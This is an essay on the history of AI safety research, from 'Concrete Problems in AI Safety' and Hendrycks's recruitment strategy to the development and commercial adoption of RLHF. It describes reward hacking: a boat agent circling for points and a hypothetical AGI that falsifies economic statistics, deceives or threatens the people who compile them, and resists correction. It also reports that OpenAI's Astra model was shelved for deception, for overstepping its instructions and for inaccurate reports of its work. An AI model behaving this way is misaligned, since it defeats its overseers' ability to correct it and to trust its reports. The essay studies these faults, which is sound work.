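Amodei later gave his reasons in two interviews. The first was Conn's *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* (2016), the August conversation in which he described the robot and the vase. The second was Wiblin's podcast *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017), made for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. Both took place after the paper had succeeded, so he may have remembered the plan as clearer than it was at the time.

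He told Wiblin that he saw no reason in principle why an AGI could not destroy humanity if people handled safety badly enough. But he disagreed with MIRI that this was the likely result, and thought there might be a better than even chance that the way to make AGI safe would become clear as it came closer. He compared safety research to a fire alarm, which is worth installing even if the smoke turns out to come from a barbecue.

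The reason Amodei gave most often was that research needs feedback from experiments. A researcher suspects that a system has a fault, tests it, finds that the suspicion was partly right, and tries again. Without this feedback, he thought, people build long chains of reasoning that they never check against reality, and they easily fool themselves. He described his disagreement with people who worried about the long term as "more tactical" than anything else.

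Amodei also said, "You can't really research AGI now because we can't build an AGI". When scientists can't study something directly, they usually find something similar that they can test today, which he called a short-term bridge. MIRI instead studied idealised agents mathematically. Amodei did not object to mathematics, but he thought talk of an AGI's "utility function" rested on assumptions nobody discussed, and he expected formal methods to be more productive once people knew how they applied to real systems.

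Both reasons depend on Amodei's belief that weak and strong systems share the same faults. A very simple agent playing a video game and an AGI can both behave unpredictably because somebody gave them the wrong objective. Amodei told Wiblin that the "explicit strategy" of the paper was to stop treating short-term and long-term safety as rival subjects. He wanted "a thread running from long term to short term things", so that researchers would identify a basic problem, work on it in today's systems, and update their methods as the systems grew stronger. He compared this approach to reinforcement learning, which researchers use both for walking across a grid and for playing Go.

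His other reasons concerned machine learning researchers, who he thought were confused about what safety meant. Most thought it meant a fear that "AIs would malevolently rise up and attack their creators", and those who knew better worried that talking about safety would encourage this fear in others. He found this a "silly state of affairs", and concluded that safety researchers should not go around with "every other word we say being AGI".

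He also wanted to give researchers problems they could work on. In the interview that Conn published, he said that much of the doubt about long-term risk came from vagueness about how anyone would work on it, and that the paper stated the problem so that "you can actually sit down and write a paper on it". This matters to researchers because their careers depend on publishing. The blogger Jeff Kaufman noted the following year, in *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, that what researchers find interesting largely decides which safety work gets done. Even at OpenAI, where most people thought safety worth considering, many did not know whether anyone could work on it yet.

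The reasons about feedback, the absence of AGI, and faults shared by weak and strong systems don't depend on what other researchers think. They justify experimenting on simple agents but not keeping quiet about the motive, because the introduction could have included a paragraph on extinction without affecting the experiment with the vases. Steinhardt's essay has such passages and still recommends research that people could start at once. Only the worry about malevolent robots, together with the paper's own complaint about speculation, explains why it says so little about the extreme case. To that extent, the paper is an example of strategic reticence as well as of the engineering framing. The reticence is incomplete, since the paper cites Bostrom on its second page, and whether it is candid is a separate question.

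### The boat that never finished

Amodei's best example of a fault that weak and strong AI systems might share comes from a boat-racing game. OpenAI used a program called Universe to train agents on computer games, including this one, in which the player is supposed to complete laps as fast as possible. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, which also speed up the boat, and the researchers could not change the scoring. The agent found a small lagoon with many targets, circled there collecting points, and never finished the race.

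Suppose the course offers N points on the way to the finish, and circling in the lagoon earns r points a second. After T seconds the circling boat has rT points, so circling scores more than finishing whenever T is greater than N/r. If the game lasts long enough, any good learning method will learn to circle. The agent had learned correctly, and the mistake was using points to measure racing.

Amodei and colleagues imagined a designer who notices that an office gets cleaner when its cleaning robot uses more bleach, and so rewards the robot for using bleach. The robot then pours bleach down the drain, and bleach use no longer shows how much it has cleaned. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

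For a powerful system, Amodei gave Wiblin the example of an AGI that runs the stock market or the whole economy. If its designers reward it according to the official growth figure, it can raise that figure by improving the economy or by altering the statistics. If people compile the statistics, it can deceive or threaten them, which is the danger Amodei and colleagues mentioned for agents that take their reward from a human. The fault is the same as in the lagoon, and it doesn't depend on the machine hating anyone.

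Amodei linked current systems to AGI in the same way when he discussed distributional shift. A Google photo program that had learned mostly from pictures of white people labelled a black person as a gorilla. He also imagined an AGI that learned in a simulation and then accidentally broke things in the real world.

But a fix that works in today's systems may not work in more powerful ones. When the boat went round in circles, the researchers could see the problem and retrain the agent with a different reward. Amodei and colleagues admitted that people can usually correct such mistakes in today's simple systems without much harm. An advertising program with a faulty objective costs its owner some revenue until someone replaces it. Mistakes in running an economy take much longer to undo, and a system that benefits from keeping its objective may resist correction. Steinhardt's essay had already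 warned that an AI's abilities might grow quickly enough to rule out "the usual process of trial-and-error", and Andrew Critch of MIRI raised the same objection with the White House. Amodei wanted to work on faults that experiments can reveal, while Critch and Steinhardt worried about a case in which the experiment itself would be disastrous.

Amodei accepted part of this. He told Wiblin that there were "almost certainly things that are very specific to powerful systems", but he had little confidence that anyone could identify them yet, and there were plenty of easier problems to work on. He would be content even if his own work turned out to be ordinary machine learning with no bearing on AGI, because that would mean nobody could have worked on safety until later, and people would do it then. Leaving the special problems until later is a small risk only if there is enough time between when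 they become visible and when they become dangerous.

### Bridges and fusion reactors

In his interview with Amodei, Seth Baum, who directs a small institute that studies global catastrophes, repeated Stuart Russell's remark that nobody in civil engineering talks about "building bridges that don't fall down" because they just call it building bridges. Baum took Russell to mean that AI researchers should take the social effects of their work as seriously as civil engineers do. The remark also suggests that safety should not be a separate subject. A researcher who accepts this doesn't need to join a movement or change their opinion of the distant future, because making a system work properly is already part of their job.

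Steinhardt used a comparison with bridges both for and against this idea. He asked researchers to put at least as much thought into building an AI as engineers put into building a bridge. But he also pointed out that a bridge has to do only a few things, mainly stay up, so engineers can rely on a few well-understood properties such as the strength of steel. A general AI would have to do a vast number of things, and nobody knows which few properties would make it safe.

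Russell used engineering comparisons without playing down the danger of AI. In slides for a talk, he answered the charge that people who worry about AI are Luddites by asking whether fusion researchers are Luddites when they point out the need for containment. When worrying about AI was compared to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, he replied that people were in effect spending billions to move humanity to Mars "with no plan for what to breathe". Both are ordinary remarks about design flaws that could kill people. Amodei and colleagues could also have discussed catastrophe in engineering language, but they mostly chose not to.

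### Praise from a sceptic

In an interview that Conn published two months after the paper, Amodei told Baum that the response had been "extremely positive", more so than he had expected. He said that newspapers and websites had presented the authors as serious engineers rather than people afraid of Terminators. AI researchers liked the paper too, including some who had spoken against long-term worries. So did people who feared an AI catastrophe, because they could recognise reward hacking and side effects as the causes of the scenarios they feared. He had not met anybody who thought that no one should work on these problems. Amodei was describing the reception of his own paper, however, and critics may not have told him what they thought.

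Published articles partly support what he said about the press. In *Google's Top 5 AI Safety Concerns*, an article for the trade publication The Robot Report, Crowe (2016) contrasted Google's view with "doom-and-gloom conversations" about the human race. MIT Technology Review wrote that Google was trying to "carve out a middle way". But reporters still brought up the threat to humanity that the papers left out. MIT Technology Review began its article by asking whether machines might threaten humanity as a whole, and recalled Elon Musk's remark about summoning the demon. A year later, when Amodei, Christiano and others published a method for learning from human preferences, Wired's headline was "Two Giants Of AI Team Up To Head Off The Robot Apocalypse".

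The sceptic Amodei named was Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who had criticised discussions of AI's dangers for being too vague for scientists to work with. Amodei quoted him as saying that these were the right people asking the right questions. In MIT Technology Review, the quotation continues: "As for the right answers—time will tell." Etzioni also thought it unclear whether the experiments would be of practical use. He welcomed the research programme because it was specific enough to test, which was what "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had called for, and he could do so without becoming any more worried about superintelligence.

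Amodei's account is the main evidence of how people who feared catastrophe responded. Some of them had reason for reservations. In the 2014 conversation, Steinhardt's conversation partner had complained that people who did not think about the problem from MIRI's point of view could work all day on very similar questions and produce nothing of value to it.

Baum thought open opposition might not be the main difficulty. He told Amodei that when he was an engineer, he used to raise the social effects of their research with his colleagues, and they would answer, in effect, "Okay, that's nice. Now get back to work." Amodei had heard similar things and did not much mind. He saw it as normal specialisation if a researcher only wanted to build a better speech recogniser and left safety to others. Even a large part of the field could do that, as long as enough people did work on safety. He thought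 too few had been doing so a year earlier.

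## How is an engineering framing supposed to turn machine learning researchers into safety researchers?

Amodei and colleagues gave machine learning researchers a list of problems and hoped that some would work on them. In 2021 Dan Hendrycks, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote that over a third of the field should be working on safety, and he explained how he planned to recruit them.

Under his plan, somebody first states a safety problem precisely and builds a benchmark for it, a shared test that scores every method. Researchers then find ways to raise the score and publish them, which earns prestige and brings students and jobs. None of these early steps requires anyone to fear human extinction. Eventually, a large field knows how to make AI systems safer and can turn to harder risks, including catastrophic ones.

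### Interesting problems in place of philosophy

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) described twelve problems for the field to work on. Two of its four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Hendrycks explained the recruiting plan separately, in a comment for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research on making advanced AI do what people want.

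He thought safety would improve through a great many small gains, more than "just a few card-carrying x-risk researchers with the purest intentions" could produce. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.) Thousands of others would have to come from the wider field, where he thought most academics would not consider research that was only about AGI. He also thought that if researchers would not work on existing risks, they would be even harder to interest in unfamiliar ones. So he would offer them interesting problems, try to make safety work prestigious, and leave out the "alignment philosophy arguments". He told people who feared catastrophe to stop sneering at researchers who did useful work for other reasons.

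Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Thomas Woodside, its first employee, developed the argument in a 2022 series of essays called "Pragmatic AI Safety". By Hendrycks's count, about 2 per cent of the papers at the main 2021 conference concerned safety, so that share would have to grow more than fifteenfold to reach a third. They argued that money alone would not produce that growth, because leading researchers mostly choose problems that interest them. They thought warnings would not produce it either, especially warnings from people who had contributed little to machine learning.

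Hendrycks openly acknowledged that he and his co-authors avoided the term "AGI" in the 2021 paper so as not to alienate readers. To prevent "needless dismissiveness", they also left existential risk implicit or wrote "permanent catastrophe" instead. He said he would have enjoyed discussing existential risk at length, but they left it out for strategic reasons, which he explained in a publication that people worried about AI were likely to read.

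### One problem, two reasons

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" sorts its problems into four areas: robustness (withstanding unusual events and attacks), monitoring (noticing hazards), alignment (giving systems the right objectives) and external safety (protecting the institutions and computers around them). It motivates each problem, usually with an example from ordinary life, and then lists things to try. For instance, a self-driving car has to recognise a stop sign but ignore one printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested building tests from such rare cases.

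In the newsletter Hendrycks went through the same problems and gave each a second reason.

| Problem | Main reason in the paper | Reason in the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Rare events | Cars and trading systems fail in unusual conditions | A powerful system might pursue the wrong goal in unfamiliar conditions |
| Anomaly detection | Operators need warning of faults and new kinds of misuse | It could expose deceptive or rogue AI systems and engineered microbes |
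| Honest outputs | People need to know when to trust a model | It could prevent a "treacherous turn", when a system that has behaved well turns on people |
| Value clarification | New technology raises new ethical questions | People might lock in bad values for good |
| Cybersecurity | Automated attacks could damage power grids | The spread of stolen models might be worse than that of nuclear weapons |

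Hendrycks and colleagues do hint at catastrophic risks. They write that an advanced system could learn to deceive people because deception wins their approval. In an appendix, they rated the importance of each problem from one to three dots. One dot meant that progress would reduce the risk of catastrophes, two that it would directly reduce the risk of "potential permanent catastrophes", and three that it would do so for the more plausible ones. Five problems got three dots and the other seven got two, so they judged every problem on their list to bear on permanent catastrophe, though a reader could start work on stop signs without reading the appendix.

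### From a problem to a publication

The first step is to simplify a safety problem without losing the part that matters for catastrophe. Research on adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered to fool a system, shows how this can go wrong. Most of it assumes that the attacker may change a picture x into x′ only if ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε, meaning the total change, by some chosen measure, is at most a small limit ε. This gave researchers a well-defined problem, and many worked on it. Hendrycks and colleagues rated adversarial robustness among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences, but they also pointed out that real attackers do not keep to the limit. Someone who writes malware only has to get it past the detector, and it need not resemble any harmless program.

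The problem also needs a good benchmark. Hendrycks had built several, including one that tests image classifiers on corrupted pictures. The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, which he wrote with Woodside's help, says a benchmark should produce one number. Existing methods should score badly on it, leaving room for improvement, but the designer should show that a new method can do better. The benchmark should also be large enough to detect a gain of 1 per cent, which usually takes a few thousand examples. If a method gets half of n examples right, chance moves its score by about √(0.25/n), which is 5 percentage points for 100 examples and 1 point for 2,500.

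Hendrycks thought that a single defect, such as awkward software, could stop researchers from using a benchmark at all. He also warned that researchers can exploit a test's quirks, and that solving a benchmark does not solve the problem behind it. Goodhart's law applies to researchers as it did to the boat in the lagoon, because they too are rewarded for something that only resembles the goal.

His advice also limits which problems can enter the chain. He recommended against benchmarks that need people to judge the answers, because human judgement is slow, costly and inconsistent. That advice suits anomaly detection, where a computer can check whether the system noticed the odd picture. It suits scalable oversight much less well, because there people cannot easily tell whether the answers are good. Similarly, in the 2021 appendix, anomaly detection got the top score for tractability, while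 value clarification and unintended consequences got the lowest. If the chain works as planned, it will draw people first to the problems that are easiest to measure, which may or may not be the ones that matter most.

The researcher then has to publish the result. Baum (2018) observed in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* that scientists and engineers win grants and places in top journals mainly for what they call intellectual merit, and that they often give less weight to a project's effect on society. A newcomer can therefore publish safety work without persuading reviewers that AI is dangerous, but reviewers also will not stop a clever paper that no longer has much to do with catastrophe.

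### From prestige to a field

Prestige will draw researchers into safety only if they admire a safer system roughly as much as a more capable one. In 2022 Hendrycks and Woodside thought that "safety" was still mostly an off-putting word, but was becoming more respectable through its association with reliability and adversarial robustness. The respect was therefore coming from the most popular part of safety research, where one more researcher was least needed.

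The best reason to start safety research early is that early researchers go on to train students. Hendrycks and Woodside argued that new machine learning techniques regularly replace old ones, so hardly any safety method from the late 2000s would have been useful by 2022. But if more researchers had worked on safety in 2009, more of them would have been professors by 2022, with students of their own. This argument answers Andrew Ng's complaint that work on distant dangers is unproductive well, because it holds even if every early result turns out to be useless.

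But students usually work on whatever their professor has grants for, and they can take up a topic without sharing the reason for it. "Pragmatic AI Safety" acknowledges this problem. Hendrycks and Woodside expected research to drift when the people doing it did not share its original purpose, so they wanted researchers and funders who feared catastrophe to keep watch over the field. They also asked safety researchers to show by measurement that their methods did not make AI more capable in general. A large field needs such a rule because its members have mixed motives and nobody can rely on their intentions. The plan therefore still depends on a core of worried people keeping their influence while newcomers outnumber them many times over.

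Hendrycks said least about the last step, from present faults to catastrophic risk. He argued that researchers who refuse to deal with existing risks will be harder to win over to unfamiliar ones. That may well be true, but it does not follow that those who do deal with existing risks will move on. A researcher could spend a whole career on present faults such as misread stop signs. This may not matter for some problems, because a method that catches deceptive models works whatever its inventor was worried about, but it matters a great deal for problems that only someone worried about catastrophe would think to work on.

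### Making researchers want to

Seth Baum, who appeared with Amodei in Conn's 2016 interview, described how that last step might happen. *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2017) distinguishes two ways to influence AI researchers. Extrinsic measures, such as regulations and financial incentives, push them to build beneficial systems whether or not they want to. Intrinsic measures make them want to build such systems, through social norms, messages from people they respect, more appealing framings of the subject, and stigma for harmful work.

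Baum thought most efforts focused on outside pressure and neglected how researchers would react to it. Laws that require owners to clean up after their dogs mostly work with little enforcement because people accept them, but a ban on burning the American flag might provoke more burning in protest. Similarly, researchers who resent being lectured about extinction might become less careful.

Hendrycks's two attractions, prestige and interesting problems, don't fit neatly into this scheme. Prestige is a reward, and it works on people who don't care about safety at all. An interesting problem makes a researcher want to do the work, but out of curiosity rather than a desire for AI to be good for people. Researchers who came for either one have no particular reason to stay when another subject offers more of it.

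In his 2018 paper, Baum relied more on researchers' conscience. He proposed that people worried about distant AI and people worried about present AI should stop quarrelling and together encourage researchers to care about the effects of their work. He recommended emphasising near-term issues, such as discrimination, military uses and the safety of medical AI, because researchers accept their importance more readily. He thought this could help with long-term risk in two ways. Researchers who get used to considering the effects of AI may still do so when the systems that are now distant arrive. And some who begin to think about ethics may go on to think about future generations, which is how many people came to worry about long-term AI.

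Baum supported the first of these by comparison with norms against slavery and racism, which have lasted. The second describes people who already worry about the long term and leaves out those whose thinking about AI ethics stopped at discrimination. He claimed only that "some portion" would go further. Under Baum's approach, researchers who work on discrimination may acquire a habit of concern but learn nothing that would help to control a superintelligence. Under Hendrycks's, researchers may learn a relevant technique by working on anomaly detection and still not become concerned about safety.

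*An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms* (2017) argued that people in AI safety should talk less about "AI risk" and more about "AI accidents", partly to improve the norms of AI research.

### Extinction on the first page

Andrew Critch, who had told the White House that trial and error would not work for superintelligence, took the opposite approach and wrote about extinction directly in a long report with David Krueger of the University of Montreal. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) asked how AI might lead to human extinction and which kinds of current research might help prevent it. They knew of no earlier technical agenda that discussed existential risk explicitly and at length. They suggested this was partly because most of the relevant work also applies to smaller problems, which researchers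 use to explain it more concretely, as in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

Critch and Krueger call the overlap with problems in present systems "a feature, not a bug", because it makes collaboration easier. Their 29 research directions include making AI systems explain themselves, learning people's preferences, and handing control back to a person when a system shuts down. They open each with a scenario showing why it might matter for human survival, and they discuss how the same research could do harm. They also warn that a technique that works on today's systems but fails on stronger ones could create "a false sense of security", and they treat the question of which techniques will carry over as a separate research topic.

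Much of the research that ARCHES recommends would fit in "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", and some of it appears there. Both recommend work on calibration, which means that when a system gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, it rains on 70 per cent of those occasions. Critch and Krueger present this work as a way to help avoid extinction, while Hendrycks and colleagues present it as a way for people to know when to overrule a machine. When Hendrycks and colleagues surveyed earlier agendas, they described ARCHES as a commentary on safety research that also considers multiple stakeholders, but did not mention that it was about extinction.

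ARCHES states the danger plainly and also uses the engineering framing, as Dietterich and Horvitz's earlier essay did. It doesn't show that doing both recruits sceptics, because Critch and Krueger wrote mainly for AI researchers who already had some interest in existential safety, and said that persuading people of the danger was not their primary goal. Hendrycks wanted to reach the researchers who weren't already interested.

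### A hypothetical thousand researchers

Simple arithmetic shows what the two sides disagree about. If a message reaches N researchers, a share p of them take up safety work, and a share r of those do work relevant to catastrophic risk, then the message adds N × p × r researchers doing such work.

To use invented numbers, suppose the engineering framing reaches 1,000 researchers and recruits 10 per cent of them, and 20 per cent of those recruits do relevant work. That gives 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 20 people. Suppose a plain statement of the safety concerns reaches another 1,000 and recruits only 2 per cent, but 80 per cent of those recruits do relevant work. That gives 16. The engineering framing produces more safety researchers because it recruits five times as many people, which more than offsets their being only a quarter as likely to do relevant work. Small changes in these numbers would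 reverse the result.

| Hypothetical change | Engineering framing | Plain statement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 16 |
| 15% of engineering recruits do relevant work, not 20% | 15 | 16 |
| The engineering framing recruits 7%, not 10% | 14 | 16 |
| Plain statement recruits 3%, not 2% | 20 | 24 |
| 30 of the 100 engineering recruits would have done the same work anyway | 14 | 16 |

In the row where plain statement recruits 3 per cent, the change is ten people in a thousand. The last row counts only counterfactual recruits, so it excludes researchers who were already studying robustness and now call it safety. It assumes that relevant work is equally common among the 70 who remain.

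The yield also depends on the audience. If half the researchers stop listening at the word "extinction", stating the risk plainly reaches 500 and yields 8. A report like ARCHES, written for people who are already interested, might reach only 100 but recruit 30 per cent of them and keep r at 80 per cent, for a yield of 24. That audience soon runs out, though, and could never supply a third of the field.

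Recruits can also change topic. Suppose that each year 10 per cent of the relevant researchers who came through the engineering framing move to something else, against 4 per cent of those who came through plain statement because they feared catastrophe. After four years, about 13.1 of the original 20 remain from the engineering framing and about 13.6 of the original 16 from plain statement. The engineering framing could gain more from movement in the other direction, because it also brought in 80 people whose work was not relevant. If Baum is right and one in ten of them comes to care about long-term risk and changes topic, that adds 8 researchers, more than the framing lost over the four years. Plain statement brought in only 4 people whose work was not relevant, so it could gain at most 4 this way.

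A message can also affect later audiences. Suppose a second thousand researchers hear about safety some years later. If nothing else changes, the engineering framing recruits 40 people over the two rounds and plain statement recruits 32. If early talk of extinction damages the subject's reputation, as Hendrycks feared, and halves later recruitment, plain statement recruits only 16 + 8 = 24. But researchers may also learn that the people offering them interesting problems had a larger fear they chose not to mention, and trust them less. If that halves later recruitment through the engineering framing, it recruits 20 + 10 = 30, two fewer than plain statement.

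The formula counts every recruit equally, so it favours whichever approach brings in more people. Hendrycks and Woodside calculated that, among researchers at the main conferences, the top 1 per cent received over a third of the citations to papers that those researchers had led. Citations are a crude measure of usefulness, but if safety research is nearly as uneven, one exceptional recruit could matter more than the difference between 20 and 16.

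## What happened when safety research turned out to be commercially useful?

Hendrycks hoped to draw researchers into safety with prestige and interesting problems. Amodei had set a stricter standard four years earlier. Kaufman reported in July 2017 that Amodei thought safety research should be valuable simply as machine learning, by letting people do new things with AI, and worth doing even for someone who never considered the long term. Amodei expected this to keep the research tied to experiments, and so make it more useful later.

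Amodei told Kaufman that an intelligent system makes predictions, acts on them, and has goals. Researchers had mostly worked on prediction and action, using tasks whose goals are easy to write down, such as recognising handwriting or winning at Go. For many other tasks, people know a good result when they see it but cannot turn that knowledge into a reward function. In 2017 the main result was that nobody could use learning systems for those tasks. Amodei feared that prediction and action would get far ahead, and that AGI would arrive while people were still beginners at specifying complicated goals. A better way of setting goals, like the one his group at OpenAI had just published, would therefore be useful at once and might prevent an accident later.

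### Why companies might not do it anyway

Kaufman asked why anyone would need to do this research out of altruism, since companies also want their systems to do what people intend. Amodei answered that transparency (understanding how a system reaches its answers) and safety are difficult subjects. He said research on them is useful in the short run but more useful in the long run, so companies will tend to invest too little in it.

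For example, suppose a project costs $10 million, earns a company $6 million within a few years, and later brings benefits worth $40 million. The company may expect to collect only a twentieth of the later benefits, or $2 million, because they come too late or go to its competitors and the public. It would then value the project at $8 million and turn it down, even though the project is worth $46 million to the world. If the early earnings were $12 million, the company would do the project anyway, and a researcher worried about safety who did the work first would do little more than make it happen sooner.

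Amodei's argument therefore applies best to research with a small but real early payoff. He also thought the work was more urgent the sooner AGI might come. If AGI needed only more computing power and extensions of existing methods, research on goals would have little time to catch up.

### Teaching a robot to do a backflip

Learning from human preferences, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), means training a system on people's comparisons of its outputs instead of a hand-written objective. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues made it work on much more complicated behaviour than anyone had before. The six researchers, who included Amodei and Shane Legg, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. They began with the practical difficulty that nobody knows how to write a reward function for scrambling an egg in terms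 of a robot's sensors. In one sentence, they connected this difficulty with worries about AI systems whose objectives differ from human values and cited Bostrom's book, but they did not mention extinction.

The agent, for example a simulated one-legged robot, starts by moving more or less at random. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and says which is closer to what they want, that the two are equally good, or that they cannot tell. A second program, the reward model, learns to score each moment of behaviour in a way that accounts for the person's choices. The agent then learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with those scores as its reward. Its new behaviour supplies new clips, and the process runs continuously.

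To fit the reward model, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person will probably, but not certainly, prefer the clip with the higher total score. If the scores in clip A add up to a and those in clip B add up to b, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

where exp(a) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power a. With totals of 2 and 1, the probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Only the difference matters, so totals of 102 and 101 also give 0.73. Chess ratings follow a similar rule, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

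Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is about 0.31 if the person chose A and about 1.31 if they chose B, so a surprising choice changes the scores more. To account for careless mistakes, the researchers assumed a 10 per cent chance that an answer was random, which lowers the probability of choosing A from 0.73 to about 0.71.

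Christiano and colleagues first used tasks with a known score, which they hid from the agent and used only to check the results. With 700 human comparisons per task, agents came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, agents learned a good deal on most of them, but the Q*bert agent never got past the first level. On the driving game Enduro, human judges rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, and the agent did better than one trained on the real score with a standard method. Each result with human judges came from a single run, so small differences mean little.

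The researchers then tried to teach behaviour that had no score. The one-legged robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. People had to judge less than 1 per cent of what an agent did. For an Atari game, the researchers estimated that human labour cost about 36 dollars, at the American minimum wage, and computing about 25 dollars, which made human judgement cheap enough to use in training.

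The experiments also produced a new kind of reward hacking. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept the same volley going endlessly. The reward model had learned only from early play and captured only part of the real goal. The remedy was to keep asking for comparisons as the agent's behaviour changed.

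Christiano and colleagues cited research on learning from human ratings or rankings going back to at least 2011, and described their contribution as scaling it up. Safety researchers made the method practical, but others also had reasons to want it.

### From video clips to ChatGPT

Christiano described what came next in his early 2023 essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He wanted to use the method on language models, but a mid-2017 prototype did not look promising enough to expand. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI around then, started a larger team, which finished a first version for language in 2019.

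*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes applying the method to Reddit posts. Evaluators read a post and chose the better of two summaries. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and the language model learned to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. Christiano thought the result looked ready for use in products, and some of the team began applying it there.

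Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method from summaries to almost any task a customer might request in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started with GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model, which had been trained to predict the next word on web pages rather than to follow instructions, so it often made things up or ignored what the user wanted. Paying customers encountered this fault every day, so recognizing it did not require speculation about future machines.

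To make InstructGPT, OpenAI had forty contractors write good answers to about 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some the contractors had made up, and trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers. The contractors then ranked several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model on another 31,000 prompts, using the reward model's scores as the reward.

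The contractors preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 per cent of the time. On tasks such as summarising a document, InstructGPT added information that was not in the document 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. Its output was also somewhat less toxic, but no less biased.

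InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called such losses an "alignment tax" and removed much of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training back in. A safety method is easier to sell when these losses are small. Ouyang and colleagues also said that the model had mostly learned the preferences of their contractors and researchers, and they did not claim to have captured human values in general.

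OpenAI used the same general method to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. By January, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users, and analysts at the bank UBS could not recall a consumer internet application that had grown faster. Within another year, learning from human preferences was a key part of training the leading chatbots, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude.

Researchers also simplified the method. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to new languages, describes three successors that don't use a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model directly on the comparisons, using the same probability formula. Identity policy optimisation also learns from comparisons but does not assume a reward model behind them. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation needs only a rating of an answer as good or bad, such as a user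 gives by pressing a thumbs-up button.

By 2026, training models to behave as people want was permanent work at the leading companies. Anthropic writes on its *Alignment* page that one of its research teams develops "methods, environments, and datasets" for making Claude helpful, harmless and honest. Ouyang and colleagues used the same three words for InstructGPT in 2022. The word "environments" suggests a good deal of reinforcement learning, but Anthropic does not say there how much of the reward comes from people's comparisons. The aim of the 2022 research is still part of how Anthropic trains its models, though the method may have changed.

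### Staff, adoption and the power to stop a release

Defenders of commercially useful safety research often say that it gives safety teams staff and influence, and gets companies to adopt the teams' methods. The evidence is strongest for adoption. A technique that Christiano and Amodei tested on a jumping robot was in a product with 100 million users less than six years later.

The evidence on staff is weaker. In July 2017 Amodei told Wiblin that OpenAI's safety team was himself and Christiano, with a third person due in a few weeks, at a company of about 55 people. Less than five years later, OpenAI's Alignment team led the InstructGPT project, whose paper had 20 authors. But OpenAI had also grown, and some of the extra people were turning research into a product. These figures do not show whether a larger share of the company was working on the problems that had originally worried Christiano.

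Influence is harder to measure, but in September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because of alignment tests. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company had described Astra as state of the art in software engineering, science and other work. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that Astra did worse than the previous model on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised task and one of reporting what it had done.

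Both faults would also matter to customers. A company that pays for a coding agent doesn't want it to change files nobody mentioned and then give a false account of its work. OpenAI therefore had both a safety reason and a commercial one to hold the model back. This is what one would expect from Amodei's approach, but it doesn't show what a company would do about a dangerous fault that customers did not mind.

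OpenAI faced other pressures too. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) described the delay as part of a wider push in the industry to slow down until safety measures caught up. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had cited a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and early evidence that OpenAI's upcoming Astra model might reach OpenAI's critical threshold for hacking ability. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed alignment tests as part of the company's routine for using a new model internally. So alignment tests can now stop a major release, but crediting that to the commercial success of RLHF would be a stretch.

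### How much did it speed AI up?

Amodei never expected his work to slow AI down. "If anything maybe it accelerates progress a little bit", he told Wiblin, adding that the effect was probably minor. After ChatGPT's success, some people who feared catastrophe thought the effect had been large, and that safety researchers had helped start a race between companies.

Christiano wrote *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* partly to answer them. He had long believed that the simplest plausible way to align AI was to train it to take actions that people rated highly. He also expected simple versions of this to run into trouble, because people cannot always judge the consequences of an action and a system might behave well only until it could turn on them. He built the simple version so that people would work on these deeper problems.

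Before 2017, he recalled, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought human judgements were too expensive to be a practical way to train AI, so they weren't interested in what might later go wrong with the method. He thought most audiences would not be persuaded by a warning that an unbuilt method would fail to fix a problem nobody had seen. A working system lets researchers test that objection. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, need the same machinery.

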